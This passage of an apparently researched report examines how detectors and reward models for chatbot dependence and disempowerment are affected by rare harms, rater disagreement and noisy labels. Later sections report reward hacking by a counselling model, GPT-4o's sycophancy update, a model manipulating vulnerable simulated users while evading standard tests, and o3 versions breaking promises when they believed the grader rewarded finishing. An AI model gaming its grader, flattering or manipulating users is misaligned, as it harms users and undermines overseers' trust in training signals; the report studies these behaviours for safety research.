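| Claims an exclusive bond | 0.13% | 14 | 318 | 4% |

This estimate is too pessimistic if the detector makes most of its mistakes on the harder negatives, which are less common in the full data than in the test sets. If it made all its mistakes on those negatives, precision for claims of an exclusive bond would still be only about 19%, or about four false flags for every correct one.

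Even the detector with a perfect score for relieving loneliness could have low precision. With seven positive messages, each of the five test sets would have 28 negatives, for a total of 140. By the rule of three, a detector that makes no mistakes on 140 negative messages could still wrongly flag about 2% of negative messages in the long run. Across the full data, that would be roughly 270 false flags alongside seven correct ones.

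How much this matters depends on the response to a flag. A chatbot that asks "What do you think yourself?" after a false alarm does little damage. If the company restricts someone's account, having four out of five flags wrong is unacceptable. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar argument and propose responding only to recurring combinations of behaviours. That would improve precision if the errors were independent, but a user who writes affectionately may trigger the same false alarm every day.

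### What label errors do in training and testing

The calculations so far assume that the human labels are correct. When labels are wrong, the effect depends on whether the errors are random or mostly in one direction.

Suppose raters accidentally flip each yes/no label with probability *e*, whatever the conversation contains. If conversations of a certain kind are harmful with probability *p*, raters flag them with probability *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. If *e* is below one half, the probability of a flag rises with *p*, so a detector trained on enough of these labels can still learn which conversations are more likely to be harmful.

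When a harm is rare, wrong flags can far outnumber correct ones. In the earlier example of raters who flip 10% of their decisions, the ratio is about five to one if 2% of conversations are harmful. The wrong flags have no pattern in common, so the detector can eventually learn to ignore them, but it needs many more harmful examples than it would with clean labels.

If raters make systematic errors, a detector can score perfectly against their labels even though most of its flags are wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are dependent, but the raters mistake affection for dependence and flag 40 affectionate users, eight of whom are dependent. A detector trained on these labels learns to recognise affection. If it flags the same 40 users when tested against the raters' labels, its measured precision and recall are both 100%, but its true precision is 20% (8 of 40) and its true recall is 40% (8 of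 20).

Random errors in the test labels have the opposite effect and make a good detector look worse. If a detector's true accuracy is *a* and the test labels contain independent errors at rate *e*, then:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

When *e* is 10%, a perfect detector cannot score above 90%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. The highest possible score is lower for rare harms. Suppose a perfect detector flags all 20 harmful conversations in 1,000, while a rater catches 14 of them and wrongly flags six harmless ones. Against this rater's labels, the detector's precision, recall and F1 are all 0.70, just enough to meet Nguyen and colleagues' first condition.

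A score above this ceiling should make researchers suspicious, since a detector can outscore a perfect one by sharing the raters' mistakes. Researchers rarely know where the ceiling is, so they use agreement between people as a guide. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. For the outcome of the disputed claim, kappa was 0.52 between the LLM judge and an expert and 0.54 between two experts. The similar figures suggest that the outcomes were hard to tell apart, and that a better judge might not have scored much higher.

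An LLM judge will usually agree better with a panel's averaged labels than with any one member's, because averaging cancels some random error. Comparing the judge's agreement with the panel to two individuals' agreement with each other therefore overrates the judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) instead holds out one human at a time and measures how well that person and the judge each agree with the others. On three datasets about software, the best judges from the original studies scored below this human baseline.

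Detectors also tend to do worst on the conversations people disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models agree with people much less on such texts. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each chatbot turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. On those turns, the LLM judge scored 0.93 for yes/no decisions, and it did worse as human agreement fell. A developer could raise a detector's measured accuracy by testing it only on cases where the raters were unanimous, but for unhealthy dependence most of these would be blatant.

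### Combining labels from raters who disagree

When raters disagree about a conversation, developers have to choose a label for training the detector. The most common method is a majority vote, which treats a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous decision. A soft label records the proportion of raters who flagged the conversation, such as 0.30 for 30%.

A detector can learn directly from soft labels. If *h* is the share of raters who flag a conversation and *p* is the detector's predicted probability, training minimises the cross-entropy:

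loss = −[*h* log *p* + (1 − *h*) log(1 − *p*)]

This is lowest when *p* equals *h*. With a majority label, *h* is always 0 or 1, so training pushes the detector towards certainty even when the raters were split. A detector trained on soft labels can support different responses at different scores, such as a gentle question at 0.30 and a human review at 0.90.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested both methods on a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. Soft labels hardly changed how often the model predicted the majority's answer (77.8% against 76.9%, a difference that could be due to chance). But they made the model better at recognising which items people disagreed about, raising the correlation between its uncertainty and human disagreement from 0.49 to 0.64.

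Making the model less confident about everything did not achieve this, because the model also has to learn which cases are ambiguous. About ten raters per item gave most of the improvement in the predicted proportions, but matching the pattern of disagreement took 20 to 50. Studies of whole conversations usually have two to five raters. With three, a soft label can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so it only roughly estimates how a larger group would divide.

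Dawid and Skene proposed a different approach in 1979. Their model assumes that every item has one true label and that each rater has characteristic error rates. For a yes/no harm, these are the rater's sensitivity and specificity. If the error rates were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of harm:

P(harm | votes) ∝ prevalence × the product of P(vote | harm) over all raters

The method estimates the raters' unknown error rates. It usually begins with the majority labels and calculates how often each rater disagrees with them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends this method when raters are likely to have different systematic habits.

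Suppose 5% of conversations show dependence. Two eager raters each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and a cautious rater has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%. If the eager raters flag a conversation and the cautious one does not, a majority vote labels it dependent. Under the Dawid-Skene model, the odds that it shows dependence are (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.9 / 0.2)² × (0.5 / 0.99), or 0.54, which is a probability of only 35%. The two flags are weak evidence because the harm is rare and the eager raters raise many false alarms.

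The Dawid-Skene model can improve labels considerably when raters err independently. In a simulation for sorting shop products, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that it was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority vote. The advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Raters looking for faint signs in a long conversation may well miss positives more often too.

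When raters share errors, the advantage largely disappears. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge sentence pairs that 100 people had also labelled. The models often made the same mistakes, with an average correlation between their errors of 0.39. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is approximately:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average error correlation)

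For the nine models, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% if their errors had been independent. Dawid-Skene and weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers. Adding more models would hardly have helped, because the formula never gives more than about 2.6 votes at this correlation.

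Even the most accurate LLM judges can make similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.56 among the most accurate judges it tested, including judges from different companies. Combining them with open-weight models, whose errors were less similar, gave the best majority vote. A team using several LLM judges to label dependence should therefore check how often they make the same mistakes before treating their agreement as strong evidence.

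Dawid-Skene also treats principled disagreement as error, because it assumes one correct answer. If most raters think a chatbot needs no disclaimer and one psychiatrist thinks it does, the model will estimate that the psychiatrist makes many errors and give that person's votes less weight, even though the psychiatrist may be consistently applying a different standard. Soft labels preserve the minority view, but a label of 0.33 could mean that one of the three raters holds a different standard or that all three found the case unclear.

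Developers can keep those explanations separate by predicting how particular raters or groups would label a conversation. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) was a competition on learning from disagreement in which entrants predicted both the spread of labels (soft labels) and each annotator's choices. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model could effectively predict an annotator's later labels from examples of their earlier ones. Pooling these predictions also produced competitive soft labels.

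Predicting every rater separately requires many labels from each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. On several subjective language tasks, this worked better than majority labels or a separate model for each annotator. A dependence detector built this way could report that strict raters would probably flag a conversation and lenient raters would not. The company would then have to choose which standard to apply.

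The best method therefore depends on why the raters disagree. Dawid-Skene suits cases where raters make independent mistakes about a question with one correct answer, such as whether the user said they had tried to stop. Soft labels or models of rater groups suit questions on which competent people differ, such as how much reliance is too much. None of these methods can correct a bias that all the raters share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* uses a small set of trusted labels to choose between voting methods. For unhealthy dependence, those labels would have to draw on information from outside the chat.

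## Reward models trained on contested or short-sighted judgements

Developers use a reward model's scores to train a chatbot, so the reward model affects future conversations, whereas a detector reports on past ones. A consistent mistake in the judgements the reward model learned from can therefore change how the chatbot treats everyone who uses it. Most experiments on this problem score one reply at a time, so applying their results to dependence or drifting framing is an extrapolation. The main exception is a study of how users rated whole conversations with disempowerment potential.

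### Learning a score from pairs of replies

Raters often choose the better of two replies instead of giving each a score. Suppose Ruth writes that talking to the chatbot is easier than talking to her friends. In reply A, the chatbot tells her she can come back whenever she likes. In reply B, it says the same and asks whether she has called the friend who sounded cold. The reward model has to learn from many such choices how to score any reply.

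The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use for replies by an AI counsellor:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(score of B − score of A), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means that raters are equally likely to choose either reply. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, so if 80% of raters choose B, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39.

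In a common form of reinforcement learning, the chatbot then writes several replies to the same message and the reward model scores them. Training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If three replies score 2, 1 and 0, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. If the reward model scores them in the wrong order, training favours a worse reply over a better one.

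### What random flips do

Random flips weaken choices between replies in the same way as they weaken a detector's yes/no labels. If raters record the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever the replies contain, and a share *p* of them truly prefer B, then:

observed preference = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

With a true preference of 0.80 and a flip rate of 0.2, the observed preference is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.68. Most labels still favor B, but the learned gap is smaller. The last column shows roughly how many comparisons a researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting that most raters prefer B.

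| Flip rate | Observed preference for B | Learned gap | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 | 20 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 60 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 540 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

If the flip rate *e* is known, developers can recover the true preference as (observed − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*). *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares several noise-resistant training methods after flipping 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler precaution, which is to treat each recorded choice as slightly uncertain. The training target is then a preference of, say, 90% for the chosen reply instead of 100%.

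Random flips preserve the order of two replies only if raters make mistakes equally often on every quality that matters. Suppose they easily recognise fluent writing but often miss encouragement to withdraw from friends. All else being equal, 80% would prefer the reply without such encouragement, a score gap of 1.39, but a flip rate of 40% shrinks that gap to 0.24. On fluency, 65% prefer the more fluent reply and record that preference without error, so the gap stays at 0.62. A fluent reply that encourages withdrawal should score 0.77 below a clumsy one that doesn't. If the reward model learns the two gaps separately and adds them, it scores the fluent reply 0.38 higher. Low agreement on one quality can therefore push a chatbot towards whatever raters judge more consistently.

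### Experiments with flipped preferences

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected replies in part of the training data and found reward models fairly robust to the change. The swaps mainly lowered the models' confidence. On one dataset, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 with no added swaps to 0.086 with 30% swapped, which suggests that the original model was overconfident.

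The damage grows faster at high flip rates. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), a ten-point increase in noise lowered performance by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The formula helps to explain this, because raising the flip rate from zero to 10% shrinks the factor 1 − 2*e* by a fifth, while raising it from 40% to 50% reduces the factor to zero. Training still helped a little at 45% noise but did harm when the preferences were completely random.

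*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that 25% random noise lowered reward models' average accuracy on a standard benchmark from 0.843 to 0.804. Accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 under what the paper calls systematic shift noise. This is weak evidence that reward models can tolerate raters who prefer the wrong reply, because a shift in ratings can leave the order of two replies unchanged, as when a harsh psychiatrist scores both a point lower.

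Jafari and colleagues, however, cite simulations in which even low levels of random noise drastically degraded reward models, and they add that their psychiatrists' disagreement was systematic. The flipping experiments also used general collections of replies and summaries, where the better answer is often easy to see. Accuracy on safety questions held up especially well in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, probably because such preferences are clear. It is much less clear whether Ruth's chatbot is too accommodating.

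### When raters prefer the wrong reply

Suppose 80% of raters would, on reflection, prefer the reply that asks Ruth about her friend, but a share *f* of them choose the more soothing reply in the moment. If none of the other 20% switch the other way, the observed preference for asking about the friend is 0.8(1 − *f*), which drops below one half once *f* exceeds 37.5%. If *f* is 50%, only 40% of the recorded choices favour asking. The learned gap is then −0.41 instead of 1.39, so training rewards the soothing reply.

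More data makes this mistake look more certain. With 50 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval around 40% runs from about 26% to 54%, so most raters may still prefer the question. With 5,000 comparisons, the interval runs from about 39% to 41% and no longer includes the right answer.

Sharma and colleagues looked for this kind of preference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from Claude users. They used classifiers, checked against one person's labels, to rate conversations for disempowerment potential. Conversations rated moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline for all three kinds of potential: distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions.

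Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs also got more thumbs-up than the baseline. Those in which users had gone against their own values, by acting on the chatbot's advice or adopting its value judgements, got far fewer. Part of that difference comes from the definitions, because the signs that users went against their values often include regret. But someone who has come to believe something false, as Owen did, usually doesn't know it.

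These ratings are unusually relevant here because they concern whole conversations, but they don't show that users liked the disempowering part. A user may give a thumbs-up to a warm, patient conversation despite one distorted claim in it. Sharma and colleagues had no ratings of alternative replies for comparison, and people who click a rating button may differ from those who don't. The pattern held across subject areas, so it can't be explained only by personal conversations getting better ratings than technical ones.

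### A preference model that made little difference

To test how a reward model would score such replies, Sharma and colleagues built a set of difficult prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with a user asking, for example, to have a claim confirmed or to be told what to do. The team kept the 360 that most readily drew disempowering replies from a model instructed to give them.

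Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and a standard preference model (another name for a reward model), trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, picked the best. Choosing from more replies gives the preference model more influence over the result. The share of chosen replies that were disempowering should therefore have risen with the number of replies if the model favoured disempowerment, or fallen if it opposed it, but the share did not change substantially.

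To find how far selection could have moved the result, the team simulated one preference model that always chose a disempowering reply when one was available and another that always avoided such replies. Compared with these two, the standard model was not a strong cause of disempowerment on these prompts, but it did not protect much against it either. Reinforcement learning can change a chatbot's behaviour more than picking the best of 32 replies does, so a weak tendency that this test missed might still matter in training.

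The grader that decided whether a reply was disempowering was noisy. Sharma and colleagues found replies that it had classified differently for no apparent reason. It also sometimes classified replies with identical advice differently because only one added a phrase such as "but you know best". They conclude that the true effect may be smaller than measured. Purely random errors would instead make the measured effect smaller than the true one. If the grader flipped 20% of its labels at random, a real fall in disempowering replies from 50% to 40% would appear as a fall from 50% to 44%.

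The prompts were multi-turn conversations, but the preference model scored only the final reply. The test therefore covers single decisions in a conversational context, such as whether to confirm Owen's suspicion at turn 14. It does not show whether the preference model's scores would have reflected how the chatbot's earlier replies led to that decision.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a developer training on short-sighted feedback is an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

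The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this change and others together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no figures for how much the ratings contributed.

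Before release, automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy and did not include the company's research projects on emotional reliance. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision.

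User trials are a weak check on a model trained on user ratings. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up rates, preferences in direct comparisons and how much people use the model, so a bias towards agreeable replies can raise both the training reward and the trial results. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, though it was harder to quantify.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how interactions change over time. Conversation-level harm poses a similar problem, but OpenAI published no analysis of whole conversations. The episode shows that ratings can favour replies a developer later rejects, but not how many users became dependent or came to believe something false.

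OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a launch, even when user trials look good.

### One label for fifty turns

If a developer has careful raters label whole conversations instead of giving momentary ratings, the developer cannot tell from the label "encourages dependence" which replies training should discourage. A conversation of fifty turns contains 25 chatbot replies, and any of them could have contributed to the label. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

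The simplest solution is to give every reply the same penalty. Harmless replies will also appear in many good conversations, so over enough data their penalties and rewards should balance out. But if all 25 replies affect the label independently and equally strongly, estimating the effect of one kind of reply takes about 25 times as many examples as it would if each reply had its own label. Putting the whole penalty on the last reply is worse. In Owen's case, that would penalize the draft complaint and miss the eighth turn, where the chatbot first treated his suspicion as a pattern.

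*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of AI agents that search for information, describes a compromise that combines a score for each turn with a share of the final result. Whether one of those agents' searches was useful is fairly easy to judge, but what Ruth's third reply contributed is harder to judge because the same words might have been harmless if, a week earlier, the chatbot had suggested calling the friend. A suitable reward would have to depend on the earlier turns as well as the reply.

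*EIBench* (2026) scores each reply by how it changes a simulated user's emotional state, and rewards replies that improve it. This could help a chatbot learn to comfort people, but it might also reward every reply in Ruth's conversation, because each one made her feel better.

### Splitting a score with a language model

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a language model to divide a conversation's score among its turns. The conversations were video calls between people, averaging 159 turns. Participants rated afterward how positive or negative they had felt. The language model read each transcript and its rating, and gave points to one speaker's remarks so that the points added up to the rating. In one version, it also received descriptions of the listener's face and voice. The researchers trained a reward model on these points and used it to train a chatbot.

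The turn scores added up to the participants' ratings with a squared error of about 25, compared with 172 for the best earlier method. But this is a weak test of credit assignment, since dividing a known total equally among the turns would also give the right sum. A more informative test compared the scores for moments when the listener looked happy with those for other moments. The difference was 0.012 for the version with facial and vocal cues and −0.001 for the text-only version, so the text-only scores matched the overall rating without tracking the listener's visible reactions.

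In one conversation, a speaker asked whether the other person had finished college. The question scored neutral or slightly positive in the text-only version, but negative in the version with facial and vocal cues. A chat transcript has no such cues. Small changes in the prompt could also alter the scores considerably.

Crowd workers preferred the trained chatbot's replies on several measures, including how interesting they were, so imperfect scores for individual turns can still be useful. However, the study was about pleasant conversation, not harm. When the harm is dependence, a positive feeling at the end of a chat may even be the wrong training target.

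### Reward models and judges for several turns

Reward models can also learn from pairs of whole conversations, but the data rarely contain comparisons that would teach them about gradual change. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most preference datasets contain either single exchanges or conversations that differ only in the last turn.

To create better pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated a user and an assistant. The assistant answered normally in one conversation, while in the other, hidden instructions made it answer a little worse at every turn, for example by ignoring an earlier request. About 31,000 of these pairs were added to 73,000 ordinary ones. When the resulting reward model chose a chatbot's replies across three exchanges, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the conversations higher than when a reward model trained without the extra pairs chose the replies. Gemini had also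 written the extra pairs, so part of the improvement may reflect its own biases.

The method suits faults that are visible in every turn. Each reply Ruth receives is good by ordinary standards, so a useful pair for dependence would need two conversations with equally kind replies, with the assistant repeatedly directing her back to her friends in only one of them. Three exchanges would also be too few to show a month of withdrawal.

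LLM judges have similar limits. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on pairs of conversations, with a single flaw in one conversation of each pair. To get credit, a judge had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. This is stricter than asking only for the better conversation, which a judge can pick for the wrong reason. The weakest judges named evasiveness as the flaw too often, by as much as 42 percentage points.

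The team designed each flaw to appear in exactly one turn and discarded pairs in which it spread to others. They also removed the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs, where human checks had found the most doubtful labels. Both steps make sense for a benchmark with clear answers, but the first would have excluded framing that drifts across turns, and the second might often have excluded it too.

In other work, judges have rated whole dialogues with moderate success. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests AI agents that use software tools, kappa between a judge and humans was 0.68 for whether the agent completed the task and 0.53 for dialogue quality. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding assistants, reports kappas of 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for the coherence of an entire dialogue. Its coherence judge still ranked pairs of clearly different systems correctly 84% of the time, but a reward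 has to be right about individual conversations, so the kappa of 0.51 is more relevant to training.

### Reward models that represent disagreement

The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply one score, which can hide why raters disagree. The learned gap between two replies is zero if every rater is indifferent and the votes split about evenly, but also if half the raters strongly prefer one reply and half the other. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that standard training therefore hides valid differences of opinion when it pools judgements into a single reward.

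Several newer reward models predict a range of scores instead. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) predicts an average score and a spread for each reply, learning from the share of raters who chose each side. The spread can signal disagreement, but it cannot show whether raters form two camps. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a full distribution of scores, which can have several peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that human disagreement often forms clusters, and that its model's predictions more often have several peaks for replies that strongly divide raters.

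Reward models could also predict each annotator's judgement separately, as some detectors do. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys systems that do this by learning a numerical profile for each annotator.

The developer still has to turn those predictions into a reward. Suppose two-thirds of raters would give a reply a 4 and one-third would give it a 2, while everyone would give a second reply 3.2. The first has the higher average, 3.33, so ordinary training favours it. If the developer subtracts one standard deviation as a precaution, the first reply falls to 2.39 and the second scores higher. The data don't determine which rule to use. Subtracting the standard deviation protects the minority, but it may also teach the chatbot to avoid useful replies that some people dislike.

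A bias that raters share can still go undetected in reward models that predict the spread of ratings. If almost all the raters prefer the soothing reply in the moment, the predicted spread will be narrow and the reward model will appear reliable. Tests of these models measured disagreement over individual replies or pairs of replies, so it is also unknown how well the models would predict disagreement over Ruth's whole month of messages.

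### Training that exploits a grader's mistakes

A detector with a blind spot misses some cases, and a chatbot trained with a reward model that has the same blind spot can learn to produce more of them. Baldo and colleagues observed this in a model that wrote the next reply in counselling conversations. Over 200 training steps, the scores from a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences kept rising, but the counselling model's results on a separate benchmark of multi-turn support peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

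The counsellor had learned habits that the reward model scored highly. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, almost every story came to include the word "galactic". Using either word once does no harm. Much like a conversation-level harm, the fault appears only when someone reads many replies together, so a reward model that scores each reply separately cannot detect it.

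Baldo and colleagues therefore had another language model read batches of replies during training, look for suspicious patterns and write penalties for them. The final benchmark score rose to 3.80. Training on multi-turn conversations did not prevent the problem by itself, nor did retraining the reward model on the habits they had discovered. The study measured counselling quality and did not test for dependence, but researchers could use the same method to look for a chatbot that never mentions a user's friends.

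In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated users' ratings. In therapy-like chats, some users gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else properly. Ratings from the other 98% therefore did not protect the 2%.

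Using an LLM judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase in either. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the users and their ratings were simulated. The study therefore shows what a model can learn from biased feedback, but not how often this happens with real users.

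A more capable model may go further and act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

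| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader's supposed preferences across 14 coding evaluations, although the strength of the trend varied. These results concern coding and honesty, and nobody has shown the same effect for dependence or drifting framing.

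If it does carry over, small flaws in a conversation grader would matter more. The grader in the disempowerment study sometimes changed its verdict because a reply added "but you know best". A chatbot that learned this could add the phrase to every instruction it gave and score well without leaving users any more freedom to decide. Baldo and colleagues noticed their counsellor's decline only because they also tracked a measure not used in its training. A developer who trains a chatbot to avoid encouraging dependence would also need a separate measure, such as asking users weeks later whether they had seen their friends.
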